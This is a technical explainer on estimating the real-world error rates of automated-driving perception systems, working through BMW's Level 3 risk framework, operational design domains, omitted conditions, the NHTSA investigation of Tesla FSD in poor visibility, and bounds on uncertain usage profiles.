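The strongest correlation in the example is 0.24, between the intrusion depth and the offset. At this correlation, if one factor is in its top tenth, the other is too about 19% of the time, compared with 10% if they were independent. If one is in its top thousandth, the other is too only about 1% of the time. This decline follows from the use of a Gaussian copula. If a common cause produced both extremes, they could coincide much more often. Even a large fleet may record too few extreme encounters to show whether they do.

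The example uses one copula for cars, which make up 72% of the stopped vehicles, and another for trucks.

### Rain that affects both detection and braking

A single factor can impair two parts of the system at once. In Werling and colleagues' example, rain shortens the detection distance and also makes the road slippery. A model that treats the two effects as independent can underestimate the risk.

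Suppose, with invented numbers, that it rains during 10% of approaches. A car needs 20 metres to stop on a dry road and 28 on a wet one. In 10% of rainy approaches, it detects the obstacle only 25 metres away, while in dry weather it always detects the obstacle earlier. It therefore fails to stop in 10% × 10% = 1% of approaches. Multiplying the overall rates of late detection (1%) and wet roads (10%), as if they were independent, would give 0.1%.

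A Bayesian network avoids this mistake by recording which variables influence which others. In its diagram, arrows would lead from rain to both detection distance and road friction. Each variable has a probability distribution that depends only on the variables with arrows pointing to it, and the product of these distributions is the joint distribution of all the variables. Engineers can therefore estimate each distribution from a different source, such as fleet data for traffic, track tests for sensors and accident research for injuries.

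*Systematic Modeling Approach for Environmental Perception Limitations in Automated Driving* (Adee, Gansch and Liggesmeyer, 2023) had already used such a network to link conditions to missed detections. Experts chose the arrows, and the probabilities came from sensor data. BMW's version adds continuous variables and extends the network from missed detections to the injury.

The rain example illustrates the method more than the product, because the system in the paper must not operate in rain. BMWBLOG, a news site about the company, reports that the real system doesn't operate in rain either. But excluding rain from the ODD helps only if the car detects it. Werling and colleagues assume that weather monitoring makes extreme weather very unlikely during the blocked-lane scenario, but don't estimate how often the monitoring fails.

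### Re-enacting a rare scenario

The customer cars have an older generation of sensors, so their data can describe the traffic but not the performance of the new system. Development vehicles with the new sensors would have to drive about 50,000 hours to encounter 1,000 blocked lanes. Instead, the team re-enacts the scenario 1,000 times on a test track. For each run, it draws the factor values at random from the distribution fitted to the fleet data.

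This makes the test conditions match the operational profile by design, so every run counts equally, without importance weights. However, the match covers only the factors in the model. The light, background and road surface are those of the test track and may be less varied than on a motorway.

The camera, lidar (laser scanner) and radar each have their own detection software. In the example, they miss the stopped vehicle 0, 1 and 2 times, respectively, in 1,000 tests each. Werling and colleagues estimate the miss probabilities with the Bayesian formula (k + 1) / (n + 2), where k is the number of misses and n the number of tests. This gives 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002, or about 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.3%.

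The car makes an emergency stop if at least two of the three sensors call for one. It fails to do so if at least two miss the vehicle. If the misses are independent, the probability of this is

p = p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ = 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

The last term is needed because each of the first three includes the case in which all three sensors miss. Werling and colleagues present this calculation with the same counts in an earlier example about pedestrians. To reach the same estimate by testing only the complete system, they would need about 100,000 encounters without a failure, a hundred times as many.

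Example 6.13 in the paper, which describes the track test, prints the three miss probabilities as 0.0001, 0.0002 and 0.0003, ten times smaller than the formula beside them gives. The voting formula multiplies two of these probabilities together, so using the printed values would make its result 100 times too small. That result would be 1.1 × 10⁻⁷, which meets the limit of 5 × 10⁻⁷, but the correct result is 22 times the limit. Even if no sensor ever missed the vehicle, the team would need about 2,450 runs to meet the limit.

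### How much depends on independence

The calculation requires fewer test runs because it assumes that the sensors fail independently. Werling and colleagues justify this assumption on the grounds that the three sensors use different physical principles, and describe it as suitable for a first analysis. They also propose training each sensor's software on separate data.

The track test provides little evidence of independence. The paper reports how many times each sensor missed, but not whether two sensors missed in the same run. If the second sensor's only miss coincided with one of the third sensor's, the voting system failed once in 1,000 runs. Applying the same Bayesian formula to the complete system would give 0.2%, about 180 times the calculated probability. Even if no misses coincided, the formula would give 0.1%.

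A common cause of misses can greatly increase the system's failure rate without changing the sensors' average miss rates. Suppose all misses happen in the 1% of encounters where a truck throws up heavy spray, and the three sensors miss 10%, 20% and 30% of vehicles there. Their overall miss rates are still 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.3%. But two or more sensors miss the vehicle in 9.8% of encounters with spray, so the system fails in about one encounter in 1,000, which is about ninety times the rate calculated by assuming the sensors miss independently.

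Werling and colleagues discuss this problem at length, noting that radar and lidar both sometimes struggle to distinguish a stationary object, such as the vehicle in the blocked-lane scenario, from its background. Measuring the miss rates within that scenario partly accounts for this shared weakness, but not for causes that vary from one encounter to the next. If engineers know of such a cause, they can split the data and estimate the miss rates with and without it. In the spray example, only about ten of the 1,000 runs would have spray, too few for useful estimates. Werling and colleagues acknowledge that dependence is hard to estimate from rare failures.

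A review by Betschinske and colleagues, which doesn't cite BMW's framework, mentions that a beta-binomial model can represent dependence between redundant sensors by allowing their errors to cluster. They think the analysis should use a complete description of the system's internal workings, because a simplified one could hide a dependence.

### From late detections to injuries

The simulation combines outright misses with late detections. For each simulated encounter, the computer:

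1. draws the type of stopped vehicle, its position, angle and mass, and the BMW's speed;
2. draws a detection distance for each sensor, using an equation fitted to the track results;
3. takes the middle of the three distances at which the sensors call for braking, since two of them have done so by then;
4. subtracts the distance that the car travels before the brakes act, with an allowance for control error;
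5. calculates the collision speed, if any, and from it the probability of an injury.

The collision speed is √(v² − 2ad), where v is the initial speed, a is the braking deceleration, set at 7 m/s², and d is the distance left when braking starts. Suppose the car is travelling at 60 km/h, two sensors signal for braking at 35 and 22 metres, and the third misses the vehicle. The middle distance is 22 metres, so with a reaction time of half a second, braking starts 13.7 metres from the vehicle and the car hits it at about 33 km/h. In a table that recorded only detections and misses, this would count as a success, since two of the three sensors detected the vehicle.

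Averaging over 100,000 simulated encounters gives a probability of severe or fatal injury of 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ per encounter. With one encounter every 50 hours, the risk is

0.02 × 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ = 1.12 × 10⁻⁶ per hour

The risk from this one scenario is therefore more than seven times the risk human drivers have in all scenarios combined. The 95% confidence interval, 0.9 to 1.3 × 10⁻⁶, covers only random variation between simulation runs, not errors in the scenario's rate, the copula or the assumption of independence.

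Two or more sensors miss the vehicle completely in 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ of encounters. Even if every such case caused a severe injury, these cases would account for just a fifth of the risk. Most of the risk must therefore come from encounters in which the system detects the vehicle too late.

A sensitivity analysis, which examines how the inputs affect the risk, suggests that the BMW's speed is the main cause. At higher speeds, all three sensors detect the obstacle later and the car needs more room to stop. Controlling the brakes more accurately would make little difference. Werling and colleagues reject a lower top speed because drivers could then use the system much less often. They also keep the filter that delays the sensors' response because it prevents false braking.

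In the fleet data, vehicles stop between lanes mainly because the neighbouring lane is congested, so the engineers' better solution is to limit how much faster the BMW may drive than the traffic beside it. They choose the limit so that the total risk stays within the budget. The paper does not give the limit or the remaining risk.

### Advantages over a table of cells

The method uses test data more efficiently than a table of cells. Dividing speed, offset and angle into five levels each would produce 125 cells, with an average of eight track runs in each. The example's equation for detection distance has only four coefficients and a noise term, and almost every run helps to estimate them. The sensitivity analysis also shows which design changes would reduce the risk, whereas a table shows only where errors are common.

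These advantages depend on the equation being right. In the example, the three factors explain about 48% of the variation in the logarithm of the detection distance, and the model treats the rest as independent noise. If an unrecorded factor delays two sensors at once, late detections will coincide more often than in the simulation. Werling and colleagues recommend adding another copula if the unexplained errors of different measurements are related.

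The example still treats outright misses much as in a table, giving each sensor a single miss probability for the whole scenario. There are too few misses to show how they vary with speed or angle.

### What outsiders can check

An outsider can check the arithmetic but almost none of the inputs. The paper leaves out BMW's fleet data, the real scenario rates, the real numbers of misses and the final risk estimate. The list of scenarios is equally hard to assess, and Werling and colleagues say they know of no method that can guarantee a complete one. BMW Group's *Level 3 highly automated driving available in the new BMW 7 Series* describes the system as very reliable in the dark. That claim would be easier to judge with separate error rates for day and night.

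Accident records could eventually provide an independent check. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the system causes fewer than 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ severe or fatal injuries per hour would take 20 million hours of use without such an injury. If 10,000 cars each used the system for 100 hours a year, they would accumulate only two million hours in two years. Werling and colleagues report that the system was operating within expected norms in the field, but give no figures.

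BMW introduced the system in 2024. In February 2026, electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026) reported that the company planned to drop it from the updated 7 Series. heise's *Autonomous Driving* attributes the news to a company spokesperson. In November, Padeanu's *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (2026) gave weak demand as the reason and reported that development was continuing. Because the updated car no longer offers the system, evidence from the road will accumulate more slowly.

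## Conditions the design domain omits or defines too coarsely

BMW's calculation and the pedestrian detector's table both start from a list of conditions. If the list omits a dangerous condition, or puts easy and hard encounters under the same name, the arithmetic can't correct for it. Engineers usually take the list from the operational design domain (ODD), so how they write the ODD affects the estimate.

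### How engineers write down an ODD

SAE J3016, which defines the levels of driving automation from 0 to 5, also defines the operational design domain. Its definition mentions the environment, geography, time of day, and traffic and road characteristics, but doesn't list values to choose from. BSI PAS 1883, a British specification from 2020, provides such a list. It sorts conditions into scenery (such as road types and junctions), environmental conditions (such as weather and light) and dynamic elements (such as traffic and the vehicle's own speed), and divides each group into finer attributes. ISO 34503, from 2023, uses the same three groups. A manufacturer goes through the attributes and states which values its system can handle.

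These taxonomies are useful for checking that no condition has been forgotten, but they don't give the frequencies the weighted sum needs, either for single conditions or for combinations such as rain at night. Their thresholds are also the same for every product. PAS 1883 classes rain as heavy from 7.6 mm per hour, a boundary from meteorology, but a particular detector might start to fail at 3 or 30 mm per hour.

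The entries may also overlap. Hsu's *Verification and Validation of Machine Learning Applications in Advanced Driving Assistance Systems* gives a similar checklist, whose entries for light include darkness, street lights, low sun, low-beam headlights and high-beam headlights. A car can encounter darkness, street lights and low beams at once, so these entries can't serve as cells.

The descriptions given to drivers are even vaguer. Hsu looked up the stated limits of the pedestrian warning systems in eleven cars, mostly in their owner's manuals, and found terms such as "severe weather", "inclement weather" and "too bright or dark". No one can measure how often it is "too dark" until someone defines the term.

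### A condition missing from the list

Suppose a low sun shines into the camera in 2% of the fleet's encounters, and the company has so far counted these encounters as day-dry. The test set contains no encounters with this glare, and the detector misses 30% of pedestrians in it.

| Cell | Share in use | Conditional error rate | Product |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Day-dry without glare | 58% | 0.5% | 0.29% |
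| Day-dry with low sun | 2% | 30% | 0.60% |
| Day-rain | 6% | 2% | 0.12% |
| Night-dry | 29% | 3% | 0.87% |
| Night-rain | 5% | 10% | 0.50% |
| All | 100% | | 2.38% |

The field error rate is 2.38% instead of 1.79%, and a quarter of all misses come from a condition the company never tested. The 2.38% rate is outside the earlier 95% confidence interval of 1.4% to 2.2% because that interval accounts only for random variation in the test.

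The problem isn't visible in the original table, whose shares still add up to 100% because "day-dry" includes every encounter that is neither dark nor wet. But the estimate assumes that the detector has the same error rate within each cell in use as in the test, and that is false for "day-dry". The detector misses about 1.5% of all dry-day encounters in use, compared with 0.5% in the test. Recording more ordinary dry days would make the 0.5% figure more precise but no closer to 1.5%.

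An omitted condition changes the total by

share in use × (its error rate − the rate the table assigns to it)

which here is 2% × (30% − 0.5%) = 0.59 percentage points. A condition therefore matters if it is fairly common or if the detector almost always fails in it. One that occurs in 0.1% of encounters can add at most 0.1 points.

A labelled sample from the field would show that the table left something out. In 1,000 random dry-day encounters, about 33 of them with low sun, the detector would miss about 15 pedestrians, while the table predicts five. If the table were right, fewer than one in a thousand such samples would have that many misses. The company would then have to find out what the extra misses had in common.

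### Searching for unlisted conditions

Adee, Gansch and colleagues (2023), in *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving*, propose a systematic way to do this. They use a Bayesian network to predict when a detector will miss an object, then look for scenes that the network explains badly. The steps are:

1. Experts draw a network of the conditions that they believe cause misses. In the case study, a miss depends on whether something hides part of the vehicle, whether part of it lies outside the sensor's view, and reflections. Reflections depend on the road surface and the light, which depend on the weather.
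2. A random 80% of the data supplies the probabilities. For each combination of conditions, the researchers calculate the share of objects that the detector missed.
3. For each object in the other 20%, they look up how probable its outcome was under the network. Its p-value is the share of training objects with an outcome at least as improbable.
4. They flag a scene if, roughly, more than 5% of its objects have p-values below 5%.
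5. Experts examine the flagged scenes. They either suggest a new condition or put the result down to chance.
6. The researchers add the suggested condition to the network, recalculate the probabilities and count the flagged scenes again. If the number falls, the condition probably helps to explain the misses.

The data came from four lidar sensors on the roof of a car driven mostly on European highways. The method flagged about 3% to 4% of the test scenes, few enough for people to examine. In one set of 62 scenes with surprising detection results, the experts suggested a cause for 33. Traffic density and the vehicles' dimensions came up most often, in 20 scenes each. Eight scenes contained labelling errors, so some apparent misses may have been mistakes in the labels.

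Adee and colleagues could test only the suggestions for which they had labels.

| Change to the network | Change in flagged scenes | Experts' conclusion |
|---|---:|---|
| Traffic density affects misses | −24.5% | Accepted |
| Traffic density affects how often objects are hidden | −49.5% | Accepted |
| Highway or urban setting affects misses | −4.2% | Inconclusive |
| Parked, stopped or moving vehicles affect misses | +29.0% | Rejected |

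Traffic density is easy to overlook when listing conditions, because it describes the whole scene rather than the object that the detector missed. If the test vehicles drove on emptier roads than the fleet does, the measured error rates will be too low in every cell, and so will their weighted sum.

The result for urban roads was inconclusive because only 863 of about 200,000 data points were urban. The researchers also had no labels for cars loaded on trailers, which the experts had suggested in five scenes. These gaps show the method's main limit, which is that it can find only conditions that occur in the data. If the pedestrian detector's test set has no low sun, no flagged scene will contain any. Adee and colleagues' random split makes this worse, because the training and test data come from the same drives and are likely to contain the same conditions. They acknowledge that the finished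 network may still be incomplete. Traffic density might only be a proxy for another variable that nobody recorded.

### How many encounters are of an unseen kind

A company can estimate what share of encounters belongs to conditions it hasn't seen, without knowing what those conditions are. I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing:

share of encounters of unseen kinds ≈ kinds seen exactly once / encounters observed

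To see why this works, we can set aside one recorded encounter at random and check whether its kind appears among the rest. It will be new only if its kind occurs exactly once in the data. The fraction of encounters whose kind occurs exactly once is therefore a good estimate of the chance that the next encounter will be of a new kind.

Suppose the company records the light, weather, road type and traffic for 10,000 random encounters from its fleet, and 40 combinations appear exactly once. About 0.4% of future encounters will then have combinations that the company hasn't recorded. The error rate in those encounters could be anything from 0% to 100%. If the error rate in all other encounters is 1.79%, the field error rate is between 1.78% and 2.18%. Using 1.79% for the unrecorded combinations too would be optimistic, because combinations that are rare on the road are probably also rare in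 the detector's training data.

The estimate also depends on how the company describes an encounter. With only the four original cells, no kind appears just once, so the estimated unseen share is zero. If every image counts as its own kind, the estimated share is 100%. The Good-Turing calculation estimates the share of encounters that will have new combinations of the listed attributes, so low sun would not affect it unless the company recorded the position of the sun.

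The formula also assumes independent observations. If a vehicle meets 30 pedestrians during one dust storm, dust appears 30 times in the data and no longer counts as a kind seen once, even though the company has met only one dust storm and may soon meet other kinds of weather for the first time. Counting drives instead of encounters reduces this problem.

### Categories that hide large differences

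A condition can be on the list and still be too broad. The detector missed 20 of 200 pedestrians on rainy nights. Suppose the company now looks up the intensity of the rain:

| Rain at night | Test encounters | Misses | Conditional error rate | Share of night-rain in test | Share of night-rain in use |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Light | 180 | 12 | 6.7% | 90% | 60% |
| Heavy | 20 | 8 | 40% | 10% | 40% |

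In use, the error rate on rainy nights is 0.6 × 6.7% + 0.4 × 40% = 20%, twice the 10% in the test. Rainy nights make up 5% of encounters, so their contribution rises from 0.5 to 1.0 percentage points and the total from 1.79% to 2.29%. (This happens to equal the result of counting night and rain separately, but the causes are unrelated.)

For a cell with two parts, the error from leaving it undivided is

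share of the cell × difference in mix × difference in error rate

or 5% × 30% × 33.3% = 0.5%. Dividing a cell changes the total only if the error rates of its parts differ and their mix differs between test and use. An engineer should therefore look for boundaries at which the detector's performance changes, and check whether the test and the fleet have different amounts on each side.

Dividing the cell makes the estimate less precise. With 8 misses in 20 encounters, the 95% interval for heavy rain runs from 19% to 64%. This range alone would put the total between 1.9% and 2.8%. The undivided cell has a narrower interval, but around an error rate that doesn't apply to the fleet.

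### Rain and distance

Even the intensity of the rain may not be enough to determine an error rate, because rain obscures distant objects more than near ones. Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Characteristics Distance*, measured this on a test road in Virginia that can produce artificial rain. A car approached a red saloon by day, once in clear weather and once in rain of 64 mm per hour, more than eight times PAS 1883's threshold for heavy rain. The resulting dataset, SensorRainFall, has 278 clear images and 317 rainy ones, at distances from about 5 metres to more than 200.

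The researchers tested five detectors without adapting them to the data. They scored each detection by multiplying the detector's confidence by the overlap between the predicted box and the true box. A detector's range is the greatest distance at which its score exceeds a chosen threshold with at least a chosen probability. With the threshold and probability both set to 0.5, the range of the detector Grounding DINO fell from 94.8 metres in clear weather to 71.4 metres in rain.

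The table gives the range averaged over many thresholds, and the average precision for small and large images of the car, where 1 is perfect. The target was always the same car, so a small image means the car was far away.

| Detector | Range, clear | Range, rain | Small, clear | Small, rain | Large, clear | Large, rain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Deformable DETR | 106 m | 57 m | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.96 | 0.85 |
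| Grounding DINO | 93 m | 87 m | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| DyHead | 73 m | 66 m | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| YOLOX | 73 m | 52 m | 0.47 | 0.22 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| GLIP | 63 m | 43 m | 0.34 | 0.08 | 0.96 | 0.92 |

Rain had little effect on detection when the car was close but a large effect when it was far away, so a single error rate for rain depends on the distances in the test. Deformable DETR had the longest detection range in clear weather but the third longest in rain, so the ranking of two detectors can also depend on how much rain the fleet drives in.

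Whether the lost range is dangerous depends on speed. If a car brakes at 7 m/s² after half a second, it can stop within 94.8 metres from about 119 km/h and within 71.4 metres from about 102 km/h. Either range is ample in town, but on a motorway the shorter one could prevent the car from stopping in time. A wet road would also lengthen the braking distance. Jiang and colleagues tested only one rain intensity, by day, with one target, so their results show that distance matters but don't give a usable error rate for pedestrians in ordinary rain.

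### Night with low or high beams

Hsu reports a test-track study on pedestrians. In 2020, testers supervised by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, drove eleven 2020-model cars towards a pedestrian dummy at 40 km/h. The dummy crossed the road from either side, stood facing away, or walked away from the car. The testers repeated the runs by day, at night with low beams and at night with high beams, on a track without street lights, and noted whether the car gave a collision warning.

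Adding up Hsu's counts gives the number of runs without a warning:

| | Day | Night, low beam | Night, high beam |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All eleven cars | 16 of 190 (8%) | 50 of 152 (33%) | 32 of 191 (17%) |
| Car 1 | 0 of 21 | 0 of 18 | 0 of 15 |
| Car 6 | 1 of 19 | 11 of 11 | 8 of 13 |
| Car 8 | 0 of 18 | 11 of 11 | 12 of 17 |

"Night" is too coarse a category for these cars. Overall, 24% of night runs had no warning, but 56% of night runs used high beams, so the 24% figure would be too low for drivers who mostly use low beams, as people do in traffic.

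The pedestrian's direction of movement also mattered, with opposite effects in different cars. Car 4 never warned of a crossing pedestrian in 19 runs across all three lighting conditions, but by day it always warned of one who was standing or walking away. Car 5 always warned of crossing pedestrians and often failed to warn of the others. Hsu found no pattern common to all the cars. The right cell boundaries therefore differ between products, so they can't be taken from a standard taxonomy.

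These are small numbers of near-identical runs with one dummy, and a missing warning doesn't prove that the car failed to detect the dummy, since the software may detect a pedestrian and not issue a warning. But cars 6 and 8 warned reliably by day and gave no warning in any low-beam run, which is hard to attribute to chance.

### Error rates tied to one city or camera

An error rate measured at night also reflects whatever else the night recordings have in common. Hsu reviewed eight public pedestrian datasets published between 2010 and 2020. Three include night images, all without a record of whether the headlights were on low or high beam. One of the eight, NightOwls, has 281,000 images, but they come from seven cities in three European countries. A miss rate measured on these images depends partly on those cities' street lighting and on the camera, so it may not hold for a fleet elsewhere.

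Suppose the pedestrian detector's 1,300 dry-night encounters came from two cameras. The detector missed 21 of 400 pedestrians (5.25%) with an older camera and 18 of 900 (2%) with a newer one, which together give the 39 misses and 3% error rate in the table. On dry nights, the error rate would be 2% for a fleet with only the newer camera and 5.25% for a fleet with only the older one. Their overall error rates would be 1.50% and 2.44%, respectively. Night and rain are equally frequent in both fleets, so correcting for those frequencies would not reveal the difference.

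If the company recorded which camera each vehicle had, it could divide the cell by camera. Comparisons between conditions can have the same problem. For example, comparing the ACDC dataset's night and rain images mixes the effect of the condition with the windscreen's effect, because the camera was behind the windscreen only for the rain images.

### Estimating the effect of a condition itself

Neurohr (2023), in *Evaluating Causal Effects of SOTIF Triggering Conditions*, presents work at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) on separating such effects. Engineers first draw a causal graph, which shows which variables they believe influence which others. They can then calculate what would happen if they changed one condition and left the things that cause it alone. If only the camera influences both the choice of night recordings and the misses, the formula is

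P(miss | do(night)) = sum over cameras of P(camera) × P(miss | night, camera)

The "do" means somebody sets the condition instead of observing it. If each camera makes half of all recordings, the rate in the example is 0.5 × 5.25% + 0.5 × 2% ≈ 3.6%. The observed rate is lower, at 3%, because the newer camera made more of the night recordings.

The weighted sum needs the error rate in each cell for the fleet's actual mix of cameras, not this causal rate. The graph is useful because it shows which variables the company must record to adapt the rates to another fleet. Neurohr notes that for a single effect, engineers often need to record only some of the variables.

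His example is a simulated junction with three arms, where a cyclist turns left in front of an automated car and ignores its right of way. The team ran 900 variations in CARLA, a driving simulator. They measured how hard the car would have to brake to avoid a collision, and calculated the effect of three conditions:

| Condition | Extra braking needed | Ratio |
|---|---:|---:|
| Low instead of high local light | 0.85 m/s² | 1.28 |
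| Parked cars block the view | 2.01 m/s² | 1.82 |
| Heavy instead of light rain | −0.03 m/s² | 0.99 |

Rain had no effect because the simulator didn't model its influence on the car. Neurohr concludes that the simulation failed in this respect. An engineer who trusted the result might merge the wet and dry cells, which would hide the condition that more than triples the pedestrian detector's error rate at night.

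The averages for the other two effects don't reflect how often each variation occurs on the road, because the team drew the simulated variations evenly from fixed ranges. Extra braking is only a measure of danger, so an engineer would need a further step to turn it into a miss rate.

### Tesla's driver assistance in glare, fog and dust

Since October 2024, NHTSA has been investigating how Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) performs in poor visibility. FSD steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver must supervise it. It relies on cameras alone, and a monitoring function is meant to detect when their view is too poor and warn the driver.

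NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) counts nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the monitor either failed to recognise common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no warning until immediately before the crash. According to Tesla's analysis, a later update to the monitor might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis in March 2026. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* reports that the analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles and that this step typically precedes a recall.

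The nine crashes show that FSD can fail in these conditions but not how often it does. The count may be incomplete, because Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labels prevented it from identifying such crashes uniformly. The number of miles driven in glare, fog or dust is also unknown. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, asks for monthly mileage by vehicle model and driving mode, but not by visibility. NHTSA could use these figures to calculate an overall crash rate per mile of FSD use, but not a separate rate for poor visibility.

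Elsewhere in the letter, NHTSA asks for information close to what is needed to estimate a conditional error rate. It asks how far away the system can detect objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and direct sunlight, and how dense the fog is, if Tesla knows. It also asks how many examples of fog, glare and airborne dust were in the data Tesla used to train and test the monitor, and which conditions the system cannot recognise at all.

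The letter defines reduced visibility as circumstances that the vehicle can't clear and that keep the system from properly classifying objects or the path ahead. Ordinary rain may not count, because wipers can clear it. Unlike the taxonomies, this definition ties the condition to the system's performance. This suits a defect investigation but makes the condition's frequency hard to find, since no weather record shows when visibility was too poor for a particular camera. To estimate a field error rate, engineers would have to convert the definition into something measurable, such as the visible distance in fog or the angle of the sun.

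Tesla's public statements are less specific. The letter quotes a post in which Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, said that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". Engineers cannot use an ODD that includes everything to choose cells. Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. By early December, NHTSA had not announced a recall or the end of the investigation.

### Leaving the design domain

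A manufacturer can reasonably argue that the list of conditions need not be complete if the system can monitor its surroundings and stop operating when they become unsuitable. SAE J3016 expects a Level 3 system to recognise when it is about to leave its ODD and to ask the driver to take over. Such monitoring can greatly reduce the risk, but it replaces one unknown error rate with several quantities that somebody must measure.

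Let d be the probability that the system recognises low sun and hands over in time, m the detector's miss rate in the glare that the system overlooks, and r the driver's miss rate after a handover. Low sun then contributes

share of low sun × [(1 − d) × m + d × r]

to the total. The other encounters contribute 1.78%. If the driver misses 1% of pedestrians after taking over, the totals are:

| Timely handovers in glare (d) | Miss rate in overlooked glare (m) | Total |
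|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 30% | 2.38% |
| 50% | 30% | 2.09% |
| 90% | 30% | 1.86% |
| 90% | 80% | 1.96% |

The last row allows for the monitor and the detector failing together. Both may use the same camera, so the detector could do worst in the same glare that the monitor misses. Engineers should therefore measure m on the encounters where the monitor missed the glare, rather than use the 30% figure for glare in general.

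A handover counts towards d only if it leaves the driver enough time to act. A warning just before the impact, as in some of the Tesla crashes, leaves almost none. The driver's own miss rate also depends on the warning. In its letter, NHTSA mentions that in 2024 Tesla changed the colour of the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and asks what studies supported these changes.

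Measuring d also requires examples of low sun. To show with 95% confidence that the monitor misses less than 10% of low-sun encounters, the company would need at least 29 encounters, with the monitor detecting every one. A monitor that reacts to anything unfamiliar could respond to conditions nobody listed, but its developers can measure its success only in conditions they know about and have recorded.

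A monitor can also raise false alarms. If it hands over without cause in 1% of the other encounters, false alarms occur in 0.98% of all encounters, compared with 1.8% for correct handovers at a d of 90%. About one handover in three is then unnecessary, and each of these interrupts a driver who may not be paying attention. Developers can reduce false alarms by raising the monitor's threshold, but it will then miss more real glare. NHTSA asks Tesla about this trade-off, including how any change that reduced false braking or slowing in poor visibility affected the number of missed detections.

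## Bounding the estimate when the profile is uncertain or changes

A company with the right cells and good error rates for them still seldom knows exactly how common each cell is. In the pedestrian detector's table, rainy nights make up 5% of encounters. Suppose the company knows only that their share is between 2% and 10%, and that dry days offset any change in it. The field error rate is then between 1.5% (with 2% rainy nights and 63% dry days) and 2.3% (with 10% rainy nights and 55% dry days).

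Each percentage point that moves from dry days to rainy nights adds 0.095 points to the error rate, because the detector misses 10% of pedestrians on rainy nights and 0.5% on dry days. The effect therefore depends on which cell shrinks. If rainy nights grow at the expense of dry nights, where the detector misses 3%, varying their share over the same range of 2% to 10% gives an error rate between 1.6% and 2.1%.

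### The worst profile within given limits

Usually several shares are uncertain at once, and they can't all be at their upper limits because they must add up to 100%. Finding the worst combination is a problem in linear programming, a method for maximising a weighted sum under limits that are also weighted sums:

maximise the sum of P(cell) × error rate, where every P(cell) lies between its lower and upper limit and all of them add up to 1

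With limits on single cells only, an engineer can solve this by hand:

1. Set every cell to its lower limit.
2. Raise the cell with the highest error rate until it reaches its upper limit or the total reaches 100%.
3. Do the same with the next-highest cell, and so on until the total is 100%.

Starting with the lowest error rate instead gives the best profile. The limits in this table are invented.

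| Cell | Error rate | Lower limit | Upper limit | Best profile | Worst profile |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Day-dry | 0.5% | 50% | 70% | 70% | 50% |
| Day-rain | 2% | 3% | 10% | 8% | 5% |
| Night-dry | 3% | 20% | 35% | 20% | 35% |
| Night-rain | 10% | 2% | 10% | 2% | 10% |
| Field error rate | | | | 1.31% | 2.40% |

Multiplying each upper limit by its error rate and adding the products would give 2.60%, but the shares would add up to 125%.

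The company can narrow the range by adding what it knows about totals. Suppose timestamps show that at most 38% of encounters take place at night, and rain sensors show that at most 12% take place in rain. The worst profile is then 59% dry days, 3% rainy days, 29% dry nights and 9% rainy nights, with an error rate of 2.1%. The three steps above may not find the worst profile when there are limits on totals as well as cells, but standard software can find it almost instantly.

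### Limits from a usage log

Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, give a formula for deriving the limits from a log. If m of M logged inputs fall in a cell, then

lower limit = m / (M + s), upper limit = (m + s) / (M + s)

Here s is the weight of the engineer's opinion before seeing the log, measured in imaginary inputs. The lower limit is the share if all of these inputs fall in other cells, and the upper limit is the share if they all fall in this one. If 10 of 200 logged encounters took place on rainy nights and s is 2, their share is between 5.0% and 5.9%.

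That range is much too narrow to use as a worst case, because it covers only differences in prior opinion. Another 200 encounters could easily include 6 or 15 rainy nights. An ordinary 95% confidence interval for 10 in 200 runs from about 2.4% to 9%, close to the range at the start of this section.

Tunctürk and colleagues study a system in which three language models read the hazard statements for a chemical from a European regulator's web page and then vote. They extend *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025), which reports a single model's reliability as a range by using many prior distributions instead of one. The system has two cells:

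| Cell | Assumed share | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Chemicals with one hazard statement | 20% | 0.1% to 3.4% |
| Chemicals with several | 80% | 4.4% to 6.9% |
| All | 100% | 3.6% to 6.2% |

When Tunctürk and colleagues let the first cell's share vary from 5% to 35%, the width of the overall range grew from 2.6 to 3.8 percentage points. They conclude that the test evidence limits the estimate more than the evidence about use does. The uncertain share has little effect because the two cells' failure rates differ by only about four points. The test evidence was also very thin, since only nine chemicals were submitted, ten times each, to each model. When chemicals were counted instead of runs, the range widened to run from 4.8% to 40.7%, even with the shares fixed. In this case, testing more chemicals would improve the estimate far more than a better usage log would.

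### The total variation bound

Sometimes a company can guess how much the mix will change but not which cells will grow. It can then use the total variation distance, which is the share of encounters that would have to move to another cell to turn one profile into the other. This distance equals half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares. From the detector's test mix to its field mix, dry nights gain 16 points and rainy nights gain 3, while dry days lose 10 and rainy days lose 9, so the distance is 19%.

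The error rates under two profiles can differ by at most

total variation distance × (highest cell error rate − lowest cell error rate)

If the distance between the two profiles is d, the cells that gain share gain d in total and the cells that lose share lose d in total, because both profiles sum to 100%. The gains add at most d × the highest cell error rate to the overall error rate, and the losses remove at least d × the lowest. The overall rate therefore rises by at most d × the difference between the highest and lowest cell error rates. Swapping the profiles gives the same limit for a fall.

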